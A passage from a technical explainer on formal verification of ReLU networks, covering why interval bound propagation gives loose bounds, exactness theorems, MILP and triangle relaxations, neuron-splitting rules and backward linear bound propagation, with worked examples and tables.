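The ReLU then halves the average radius. To see why, consider a neuron with interval [−1, 3]. Reversing the signs of all its weights gives [−3, 1], and the two cases are equally likely. After the ReLU their widths are 3 and 1, which average 2, half of the original 4. A neuron that is always active keeps its full width, but its mirror image is always inactive and has width zero, so the average is again half. From one layer's pre-activations to the next, the average radius therefore grows by a factor of

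√(n/π) = √(512/π) ≈ 12.8.

The true spread hardly grows from layer to layer. When 512 effects have random signs, most of them cancel, and their sum is typically about √512 ≈ 23 times the size of one effect instead of 512 times. He initialisation sets the weight variance so that the typical size of the activations stays constant across layers, and the typical size of small changes to the input does too. If the box is so small that few ReLUs change state, and the network is much wider than it is deep, the exact radius stays near its first-layer value of 25.5ε.

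The table shows the result for ε = 0.001 and inputs with a mean square of 1, which give typical pre-activations of about 1.4 in every layer.

| Layer | Exact radius (approx.) | Interval radius (approx.) | Neurons that look unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.33 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.026 | 4.2 | over 99% |
| 4 | 0.026 | 53 | nearly all |

By the third layer, the intervals are wider than the typical pre-activations and say almost nothing about which neurons are active.

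Mao and colleagues measure looseness by the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius, which they call tightness. For two-layer ReLU networks with random weights, their formula gives a tightness of about √(π/n), or 1/12.8 for n = 512, which agrees with this estimate. They also prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth in linear networks, and they observe the same pattern in convolutional ReLU networks. Smaller starting weights don't improve tightness, because they shrink both radii by the same factor. But smaller weights do keep the interval radii from exploding, which is why *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) proposes a special initialisation for training with IBP.

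### Measurements on trained networks

The factor of 12.8 does not carry over directly to trained networks, because their weights are not random. Their intervals are still very loose unless training aims to tighten them. Mao and colleagues estimated tightness for small convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, using a version of the ratio for very small boxes. For a network trained on adversarial examples with ε = 2/255, tightness was 0.001, so the intervals were about 1,000 times too wide. For a network of the same shape trained with IBP, tightness was 0.80.

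Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared plain intervals with a symbolic method that keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs. With input intervals of width 0.02, they obtained these average output widths for three networks with ordinary training:

| Network | Plain intervals | Symbolic method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 4.70 | 0.62 |
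| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 1,088.51 | 1.20 |
| 6 layers of 500 neurons | 35.15 | 0.08 |

The symbolic bounds are also sound, so the true widths can't be larger than those in the last column. Plain intervals were at least 7 times too wide on the smallest network and at least 400 times too wide on the other two. The four-layer network has the widest intervals, so depth alone does not determine how loose the bounds become.

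### A nearly exact network always exists

Interval bounds can be looser for one network than for another that computes the same function. For example, the networks 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first network, where x appears twice, and [0, 1] for the second, where x appears once.

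*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses the same function as an example and proves a more general result. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set, and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which IBP gives bounds within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on every box in the set. For boxes that contain a single point, this reduces to the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

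The proof cuts f horizontally into slices of height at most δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices. Each slice has its own small network, which approximates it by adding up "bumps". A bump equals 1 on one block of a fine grid and falls to 0 just outside it. The network then clips the sum of the bumps, s, at 1 by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − s). However loose the interval for s is, the clipped result stays between 0 and 1, so a slice can add no more error than its own height. On any box, at most four slices add any error, two near the minimum of f and two near the maximum, so the error at each end of the output interval is at most δ.

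Baader and colleagues conclude that if an accurate and robust network exists, there is also a network with about the same accuracy that IBP can prove robust. They don't offer a way to train it, and it can be enormous. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, but their construction is also exponential in the size of the function's domain. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists in general, because it would give a fast way to approximate the range of an arbitrary network, a problem at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

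### No network is exact at every radius

Two years later, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict their first. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers a classifier that should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive one at 0. The sign should stay correct within any distance r < 1 of each point, so the three regions may come arbitrarily close to touching. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but no ReLU network of any shape lets IBP prove it for every r < 1.

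The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, shows the difficulty. Its true minimum for x in [−r, r] is 1 − r, which is positive for every r < 1. IBP allows both ReLUs to equal r at once and gives 1 − 2r, so it proves the middle region only for r < 0.5. A steeper network does better:

1 − k·ReLU(x − 1 + 1/k) − k·ReLU(−x − 1 + 1/k).

For k ≥ 1, IBP proves the outer regions for every r < 1 and the middle one for every r < 1 − 1/(2k). With k = 100, it succeeds for every r < 0.995. IBP succeeds at any fixed radius below 1 if k is large enough, as the 2019 theorem would suggest, but it fails on each network at some larger radius still below 1.

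The general proof starts from continuity, which forces the output to be zero at −1 and at 1, where the regions meet. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, there is an interval strictly between them for which IBP's output range contains that value. So for some interval strictly inside (−1, 1), IBP can't rule out an output of zero. Their proof goes through the network's operations one at a time, and IBP loses the information at addition. If two different pairs of numbers have the same sum, the centre of the box around them has that sum too, even if no input produces the pair at the centre.

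Mirman and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy in image classification. On CIFAR-10 at the time, certified accuracy was about 60% and ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for that explanation, because it depends on regions that almost touch, whereas a benchmark uses one fixed radius. Their other result applies to a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose that points are spaced 2 apart, their labels alternate between 1 and −1, and the network must output exactly those values at the points. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP can't prove such a network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 25 or more when α = 0.1. A network with one hidden layer is a sum of ramps, and each change of direction needs another ramp. IBP adds up slopes that cancel in the actual function.

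### Exactness beyond intervals

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which functions can be computed by a network for which a given method gives exact bounds on every box of inputs. For IBP, these include all piecewise linear functions of one variable that only rise or only fall, but not |x|. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation keep some of the dependence between neurons, and can also be exact for convex functions of one variable such as |x|. A method that approximates each ReLU separately by a convex region cannot give exact bounds on every box for any network that computes max(x, y).

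According to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, convex relaxations can give loose bounds even when they treat all the neurons in a layer together. A convex region has no gaps or dents, so if the true set of activations has any, a convex region containing that set must include unreachable points. A later layer can have its minimum over the region at one of those points, which makes the lower bound too low, by an arbitrarily large amount in some cases. Rewriting the network with extra ReLUs or dividing the input set into suitable pieces can make these methods exact, but computing exact bounds remains NP-hard.

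All these impossibility results assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function rounded to floating-point values, some network has interval bounds that equal the function's minimum and maximum on every box within [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. The continuity argument for the three points no longer applies, because the output can jump from positive to negative between the largest floating-point number below 1 and 1 itself.

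## Why do later verification steps need tight bounds?

When IBP fails to prove a property, a verifier can pass its bounds to a slower method that can prove more, such as a mixed-integer program, a linear program or branch and bound. These methods use the bounds l and u as constants in their formulas. Loose bounds leave more cases to check and weaken what the solver can prove about each one, though the results are still correct.

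### Stable neurons need no case distinction

Many verifiers examine the active and inactive cases of an unstable neuron separately, which they don't need to do for a stable one. According to Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, this case splitting often takes more computation than any other part of verification.

With IBP's bounds, all four hidden neurons of the running network look unstable, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Only five of them occur, because z₃ is never positive and z₄ can take either sign only when z₁ and z₂ are both positive. An upper bound of zero or less on z₃ would rule out eight combinations, and proving another neuron stable would halve the rest.

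Stable neurons also make the problem smaller, because a program can merge active ones into the next layer and delete inactive ones. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that this removes the whole layer if every neuron in it is stable.

Bounds can also replace part of a network. Ostrovsky and colleagues cut the incoming connections of selected neurons in a convolutional network and treat those neurons as new inputs that can take any value within their bounds. The smaller network can produce every output that the original can, so a proof for the smaller one also covers the original. A counterexample in the smaller network may be impossible in the original, in which case the method restores some connections and tries again. Loose bounds make such false counterexamples more likely. The method reduced the running time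 of an existing verifier by 15.7% on average.

### The big-M encoding

A mixed-integer linear program can describe an unstable ReLU exactly. Such a program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU needs one extra variable, δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

a ≥ z

a ≤ uδ

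a ≥ 0

δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove that these constraints are equivalent to a = max(z, 0) whenever l ≤ z ≤ u. (They write x, y and a for what are z, a and δ here.) The proof checks the two values of δ:

- If δ = 0, then a ≤ uδ becomes a ≤ 0. Together with a ≥ 0, this gives a = 0, and a ≥ z then allows only z ≤ 0. The remaining constraint, a ≤ z − l, always holds because z is at least l.
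- If δ = 1, then a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then allows only z ≥ 0. The remaining constraint, a ≤ u, always holds because z is at most u.

The "M" in the name is a constant large enough to switch a constraint off, a role played here by −l and u. Larger constants would also work, so the encoding remains exact with loose bounds, but unsound bounds make it incorrect. For example, if a verifier used 1.9 as the upper bound on z₁ in the running network, the constraints would exclude the input (1, 1), and the solver would report a minimum of 0.3 for y instead of 0.2.

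Loose bounds make the program slow to solve because of how solvers handle the δ variables. A solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1. The problem then becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve and whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If that bound isn't good enough, the solver fixes one δ at 0 and then at 1 and solves a new linear program for each case.

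Suppose a verifier used −1,000 and 1,000 as the bounds on z₃ and kept IBP's bounds for the other neurons. At the input (1, 1), z₃ is −1.5, so a₃ should be zero. But if δ is 0.49925, both upper limits on a₃ are 499.25. The linear program then gives y ≥ −499.05, although the true minimum is 0.2. Fixing this neuron's δ at 0 or 1 undoes the effect of the loose bounds. But if a network has hundreds of such neurons, the linear programs may remain useless until the solver has fixed most of the δ variables, and by then it is close to trying every combination.

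### The triangle relaxation

The same calculation works for any l and u, and it shows exactly what a fractional δ allows. The constraint a ≤ uδ requires δ to be at least a/u. The constraint a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) requires δ to be at most (z − l − a)/(−l). A suitable δ exists if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one:

a/u ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l).

Multiplying both sides by −lu, which is positive for an unstable neuron, and collecting the terms with a gives

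a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound on a is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), called the triangle relaxation. All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so no smaller convex region contains the graph.

The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −lu/2. Its upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes this room as "vertical slack" and notes that tighter bounds reduce it. Some examples:

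| Bounds on z | Area of the triangle | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 2 | 1 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [−3.5, 0.5] | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| [−3.5, 3.5] | 6.125 | 1.75 |
| [−3.5, −1.5] | 0 (stable) | 0 |

Halving both bounds halves the gap and reduces the area to a quarter. The gap is always smaller than both −l and u, so a neuron that is only just unstable adds little error. Tightening the bound closer to zero reduces the gap more than tightening the other bound by the same amount. For [−3.5, 0.5], lowering the upper bound by 0.25 reduces the gap from 0.44 to 0.23, but raising the lower bound by 0.25 reduces it only to 0.43.

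According to Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex used the flat limit a ≤ u instead of the sloping line, while Planet, a verifier that Ruediger Ehlers published in 2017, used the triangle. The flat limit encloses an area of u²/2 − lu, more than twice that of the triangle.

The big-M encoding of a single ReLU is ideal. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) explains that this means every corner of the relaxed region has a whole-number δ. If z is constrained only by its bounds, no linear constraints can tighten the relaxation further. The encoding is no longer ideal when z is a weighted sum of other variables, as it is in a network.

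### A proof for the running network

The triangle relaxation turns the verification of the running network into a linear program. With IBP's bounds, the upper lines are

- a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1, from the bounds [−2, 2]
- a₃ ≤ (z₃ + 3.5)/8 = (a₁ + a₂)/8, from the bounds [−3.5, 0.5]
- a₄ ≤ z₄/2 + 1 = (a₁ − a₂)/2 + 1, from the bounds [−2, 2].

Since y = 2.2 − a₃ − a₄, the program looks for the largest possible a₃ + a₄. Adding the last two lines gives

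a₃ + a₄ ≤ 1 + (5/8)a₁ − (3/8)a₂.

The right side is largest when a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0. The input (1, 1) allows both values, so a₃ + a₄ can reach 2.25. The linear program therefore gives y ≥ −0.05. This bound is tighter than IBP's −0.3 but still doesn't prove the property.

The linear program's minimum is −0.05 instead of the true 0.2 entirely because its solution has the wrong value for a₃. The solution is at (1, 1), where z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0 and z₄ = 2, and the program sets a₁, a₂ and a₄ to the correct values of 2, 0 and 2. But z₃ is −1.5, halfway between its bounds of −3.5 and 0.5, and the upper line there allows a₃ to be 0.25 instead of 0.

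Once the verifier knows that z₃ is never positive, which linear bound propagation can show, a₃ is zero. The only remaining term is a₄, which is at most (a₁ − a₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so

y ≥ 2.2 − 2 = 0.2.

This proves the property, and the bound is exact. Changing the bound on one neuron was enough to do this, and the triangles for z₁, z₂ and z₄ are no smaller than before.

As with IBP, the linear program can prove that y is positive even if the upper bound on z₃ is slightly above zero. If that bound is some u between 0 and 0.5, the linear program gives y ≥ 0.2 − 2u/(u + 3.5), which is positive for any u below about 0.39, whereas IBP needs u below 0.2.

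| Upper bound on z₃ | IBP | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | y ≥ −0.3 | y ≥ −0.05 |
| 0.3 | y ≥ −0.1 | y ≥ 0.04 |
| 0 or less | y ≥ 0.2 | y ≥ 0.2 |

### Choosing which neuron to split

A verifier can also prove the property without a better bound on z₃ by splitting that neuron. If the neuron is inactive, a₃ = 0 and y ≥ 0.2. If it is active, a₁ + a₂ must be at least 3.5, but the upper lines for a₁ and a₂ add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The active case is therefore impossible, and one split completes the proof.

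Splitting any of the three neurons other than z₃ leaves one subproblem with the same lower bound of −0.05, as long as the bounds on the unsplit neurons don't change. This is because the solution at (1, 1) already has the correct values of a₁, a₂ and a₄, so it remains feasible in one of the two subproblems. The verifier would eventually have to split z₃ anyway, and any earlier splits would be wasted.

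Because the order matters, verifiers use rules to choose the next neuron to split, and many of these rules depend on l and u. Swisa and Katz (2025) describe several in *Learning to Split*, including Polarity, which favours neurons whose interval is most evenly balanced around zero. With IBP's bounds, Polarity would choose z₁, z₂ or z₄ first, since they all have the interval [−2, 2], and leave z₃ until last.

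The BaBSR rule, from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much splitting a neuron would raise the lower bound on the output. Its score combines two terms. The first is the gap −lu/(u − l) multiplied by a measure of how strongly the neuron affects the output bound, and the second accounts for the neuron's bias. In the running network, z₄ scores 1, z₁ scores 0.625, and z₂ and z₃ both score 0. For z₃, the gap term is 0.4375 and the bias term is −0.4375, so they cancel. Splitting z₃ helps only by changing the first-layer terms, which the score leaves out because recomputing them for every neuron would take too long.

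Both rules therefore start with the wrong neuron here, although we can't conclude much about their general performance from one small network. BaBSR would not have started with the wrong neuron in its usual setting, because Bunel and colleagues combine it with tighter bounds that show z₃ is negative before any split.

Swisa and Katz train a program to choose the splits instead. For each neuron, it receives l and u, along with the scores of the existing rules and information about the progress of the search. On the aircraft collision avoidance networks, it solved more problems than the fixed rules and reduced the average time by 6% to 56%, depending on the rule and the type of problem.

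### Relaxing the ReLU together with its linear layer

The triangle is the best convex description of a₃ in terms of z₃ alone. But z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5, and the triangle ignores which values of a₁ and a₂ produced the sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the ReLU and the linear layer before it together. It describes the smallest convex region that contains every combination of the previous layer's outputs and the neuron's own output, where each previous output can take any value between its lower and upper bounds.

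For a₃, with a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 2, their formula gives two upper limits:

a₃ ≤ a₁/4 and a₃ ≤ a₂/4.

The triangle's upper line, a₃ ≤ (a₁ + a₂)/8, is the average of these two limits, so it is never stricter than both. The difference is decisive at a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, where the triangle allows a₃ to be 0.25 and the new limits force it to be zero. Using a₃ ≤ a₂/4 and the same line for a₄ as before,

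a₃ + a₄ ≤ a₂/4 + (a₁ − a₂)/2 + 1 = 1 + a₁/2 − a₂/4 ≤ 2.

This gives y ≥ 0.2 and proves the property even though the upper bound on z₃ is still 0.5. A stronger relaxation can therefore make up for a loose bound, but its coefficients still depend on the bounds on a₁ and a₂.

A neuron with many inputs can need exponentially many of these inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the most violated one in linear time, so a verifier can add inequalities as needed instead of listing them all. They also prove that the inequalities can lower the upper limit on a neuron's output below the triangle's by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, a fast method that used a few of these inequalities verified more images than a linear program with the full triangle at every neuron.

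The benefit is less clear for mixed-integer programs. An earlier encoding by Ross Anderson and others achieves the same relaxation by adding continuous variables. According to Plate and colleagues, its inventors found no significant speed-up over big-M in their tests, and big-M remains the most widely used encoding.

Semidefinite relaxations, which optimize over matrices instead of separate numbers, start from another exact description of the ReLU: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. These constraints don't contain l or u, but the bounds are still useful for removing stable neurons. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) use interval bounds to remove these neurons before building their relaxation. They prove that the relaxation is exact for a network with one hidden layer if each unstable neuron shares inputs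 with at most one other unstable neuron and some further conditions hold. Tighter bounds can show that more neurons are stable, which makes the requirement on shared inputs easier to meet.

### An early measurement of the effect

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the bounds matter by removing parts of their verifier one at a time. The absolute running times are now mainly of historical interest, but few later experiments changed the bounds so drastically. The verifier computed bounds with IBP, used linear programs for neurons that still looked unstable, and passed the big-M encoding to a commercial solver. For each test image of a handwritten digit, it checked whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could alter the label given by a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that had been trained to be provably robust.

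| Version of the verifier | Mean time for bounds | Mean time for solving | Total | Mean number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds not restricted to the input box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

In the unrestricted version, the bounds had to hold for every possible image, and the verifier imposed the small box around the test image only in the final program. The network, solver and questions were the same in both versions, so the rise in solving time from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds is good evidence that looser bounds slow the solver. The full time was longer, because the 56.47 seconds excludes a one-time 3,593 seconds spent computing bounds that the verifier could reuse for all images. The test compares only two extremes, a small box and the set of all images, so it doesn't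 show how much a modest improvement in the bounds would help.

In the symmetric version, the verifier replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Three earlier verifiers had used symmetric bounds. For z₃ in the running network, the replacement changes [−3.5, 0.5] to [−3.5, 3.5]. The linear program's lower bound on y then falls from −0.05 to −0.8, which is worse than IBP's bound.

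Computing bounds, rather than solving the final program, takes up 97% of the 4,598 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues don't explain this increase. A likely reason is that their bounding step solves linear programs with the same encoding, so looser coefficients in one layer lead to looser bounds and more work in the next. The time to solve the final program rises from 0.08 to 133 seconds, which is an underestimate because the solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on 3% of the images.

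Another test supports the view that the bounds themselves matter. When the verifier skipped IBP and used linear programs from the start, bounding took more than twice as long, but the number of subproblems stayed at 1.9.

### Unstable neurons and running time

Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks with different numbers of unstable neurons. The table shows averages per image for five digit classifiers, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The verifier can eliminate a wrong label if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another label's score.

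| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 s |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 s |
| Fully connected, semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

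Certified training minimizes a proven upper bound on the worst-case error, and the semidefinite method is another version of certified training. Adversarial training trains the network on altered images that an attack has found.

The total number of ReLUs predicts the running time poorly. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took 39 times as long.

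This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability, because the two networks have different weights. The verifier also eliminated fewer labels for the slower network, which left more scores to compare. Certified training may also make a network easier to verify in other ways. Verification time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. Verifying a residual network for colour images took only 15 seconds on average despite its 1,906 unstable neurons, although the network misclassified 73% of the images even without any changes to them.

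The results also show that typical running times are far below the worst case. An extra 425 unstable neurons multiply the worst-case number of subproblems by 2⁴²⁵, or about 10¹²⁸, but the running time increased by a factor of 39. The solver never examines most of these subproblems individually, because it can discard large groups of them with a single linear program. Tighter bounds also help it do this by making each linear program more accurate.

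### Recent evidence

Plate and colleagues ran a more controlled test of moderate improvements. They trained 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers to approximate three functions of two variables, then used a mixed-integer program to find each network's minimum. They solved every problem twice with the same network and solver, once using interval bounds and once using bounds from linear programs.

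The tighter bounds reduced the average width of the intervals to 54% of the width with interval bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, the typical solving time fell to 57% of the original. But the solver finished almost the same number of problems within the 300-second limit, 912 with the tighter bounds and 911 with the interval bounds.

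A second experiment shows that smaller coefficients alone do little to reduce solving time. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues chose these constants to make the weights small, which reduced the interval widths to 39%, a larger reduction than the linear programs achieved. Yet the solving time fell only to 94%, and no additional neurons became stable. This is expected because z, l and u all shrink by the same factor, so the triangle keeps its shape relative to the neuron's true range and the relaxation gives the same bound on the output.

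Stable neurons and accurate relaxations also help in different ways. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained networks with penalties for different causes of slow solving. The table shows averages for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each, trained to approximate a standard test function. The relaxation gap is the difference between the network's true minimum and the lower bound from the first linear program.

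| Penalty during training | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Subproblems | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 351 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 s |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.01 | 693,029 | 582 s |
| Relaxation gap and interval widths | 77 | 0.00 | 204 | 0.6 s |

Closing the gap without stabilizing any neurons still left the solver with hundreds of thousands of subproblems. The networks have different weights, so the table compares training methods, not different bounds for one network. The task also differs from verification because finding a minimum requires an input that attains it as well as a lower bound, and the solver may have to fix many unstable neurons as active or inactive to find that input. A positive lower bound from the first linear program is enough to prove that an output is positive, however many neurons are unstable.

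## How do linear bounds track dependence between neurons?

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network inputs and minimizes or maximizes these functions over the input box only at the end. Effects of opposite sign can therefore cancel first. IBP misses this cancellation because it reduces every neuron to two numbers, a lower and an upper bound, before moving to the next layer.

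In the running example, IBP gives z₃ an upper bound of 0.5. Linear bounds keep enough of the dependence between a₁ and a₂ to show that z₃ never exceeds −0.5.

### Two lines around each ReLU

A ReLU isn't linear, so the method encloses its graph between two lines. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation:

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin:

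a ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

The lower bound a ≥ αz is sound for every α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Setting α = 0 gives a ≥ 0, and setting α = 1 gives a ≥ z. For a stable neuron, the upper and lower bounds both coincide with the ReLU, so the method loses no precision there.

The triangle relaxation imposes both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which is stricter than either bound alone. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which allows only one linear lower bound per neuron because the number of constraints could otherwise grow exponentially. If every substitution through an unstable neuron produced two expressions instead of one, a hundred such neurons could produce 2¹⁰⁰ expressions.

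### Substituting backward to the input

The first-layer neurons of the running network have bounds of −2 and 2, so their upper lines are a₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. Both activations have positive weights in z₃, which gives

z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5

≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 1.5

= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 1.5

= x₁ − 1.5.

The x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ is at most 1, z₃ is at most −0.5, so its neuron is always inactive. The exact upper bound is −1.5, so the bound of −0.5 is still too high by 1. At the input (1, 0), for example, both activations equal 1, but their upper lines equal 1.5.

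When an activation has a negative coefficient, an upper bound on the sum needs a lower bound on that activation, so the method uses the lower line instead. Let c be the row of coefficients on a layer's activations, and split it into c⁺ and c⁻ as before. Then

c·a ≤ c⁺·(sz + t) + c⁻·(αz),

where s = u/(u − l) and t = −lu/(u − l) are the slope and offset of the upper line, and each neuron has its own s, t and α. This is the sign split of IBP with lines in place of numbers. The right side is linear in z, and z = Wa + b turns it into a linear function of the activations one layer earlier. The same two steps repeat until only the inputs remain:

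```
input:  row c of coefficients on z[k], constant d = 0
        upper slopes s, offsets t and lower slopes alpha
        for the ReLUs of layers 1, ..., k-1

for j = k, k-1, ..., 2:
    d = d + c · b[j]
    c = c W[j]                                       # now acts on a[j-1]
    d = d + max(c, 0) · t[j-1]
    c = max(c, 0) * s[j-1] + min(c, 0) * alpha[j-1]  # now acts on z[j-1]

d = d + c · b[1]
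c = c W[1]                                           # now acts on x
upper bound = max(c, 0) · u_x + min(c, 0) · l_x + d
```

The symbol · is a dot product, and * multiplies entry by entry. For a stable neuron, both slopes are 1 if it is active or 0 if it is inactive, and the offset is 0. To bound neuron i of layer k, c starts with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Programs usually stack the c vectors for many neurons as rows of one matrix. The lower bound uses the same formulas with max(c, 0) and min(c, 0) swapped throughout.

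The program has to split c again at every layer because each entry of c sums the effects of many paths through the later layers, so its sign can differ from that of any single weight. The last line is the exact formula for one linear layer over a box. If the input set is an ℓp ball, the dual-norm formula replaces it.

Backward substitution also handles residual connections well, because coefficients that reach the same activation along different paths are added together. In the earlier example, a layer adds −a/2 to its input a, which lies in [0, 2]. The coefficients 1 and −1/2 sum to 1/2 and give [0, 1], where interval addition gave [−1, 2]. A program must collect the coefficients from every path before substituting further back. LeCates and Wu (2026) do this in their C++ tool Luna, described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, by counting, for each operation,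 how many later operations have yet to send their coefficients.

### Why every earlier layer comes first

The slopes and offsets depend on l and u, so the program needs pre-activation bounds for every earlier layer before it can bound layer k. It bounds the first layer directly, the second with a backward pass through one layer of ReLUs, the third with a pass through two, and so on. The number of steps therefore grows with the square of the depth.

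*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, which introduced CROWN, gives the method's total time complexity as O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. Each step multiplies two n by n matrices, while IBP only multiplies matrices by vectors and needs O(mn²) operations. With seven layers and 1,024 inputs, outputs and neurons per layer, full backward substitution takes about 45 billion multiplications and IBP about 15 million. Doubling the depth multiplies the count by 4.3 for backward substitution and by 2 for IBP.

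Luna runs IBP first and starts backward passes only for neurons that IBP leaves unstable, because tighter bounds on a stable neuron wouldn't change the lines that bound its ReLU.

A method called CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), reduces computation by taking all the hidden bounds from IBP and running a single backward pass from the output. On the running network with α = 0, it gives y ≥ −0.05. This is tighter than IBP's −0.3 but not enough for a proof, because the upper line for a₃ still uses IBP's bound of 0.5 on z₃.

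*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation by stopping the substitution after a fixed number of layers. The program then inserts the linear functions of the input that it has already computed for the layer it has reached. If it stops after one layer, the calculation runs forward like IBP, but with two linear functions per neuron instead of two numbers. The time then grows in proportion to depth. The bounds are looser than with full substitution, and the program has to store a coefficient for every input of the network, which takes a lot of memory for images.

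### A slope that makes the bound worse than IBP's

In z₄ = a₁ − a₂, the second weight is negative, so the upper bound uses the upper line for a₁ and the lower line for a₂:

z₄ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1 − αz₂ = (0.5 − α)x₁ + (0.5 + α)x₂ + 1.

The maximum over the box is |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + α + 1. This equals 2, which is exact, for any α from 0 to 0.5, and 1 + 2α for larger α. With α = 1 the bound is 3, worse than IBP's 2.

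The bound of 3 occurs at the input (−1, 1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −2. Both activations are zero there, but the upper line allows a₁ to be as high as 1, and the lower line a ≥ z allows a₂ to be as low as −2. IBP gives a tighter bound because its lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative.

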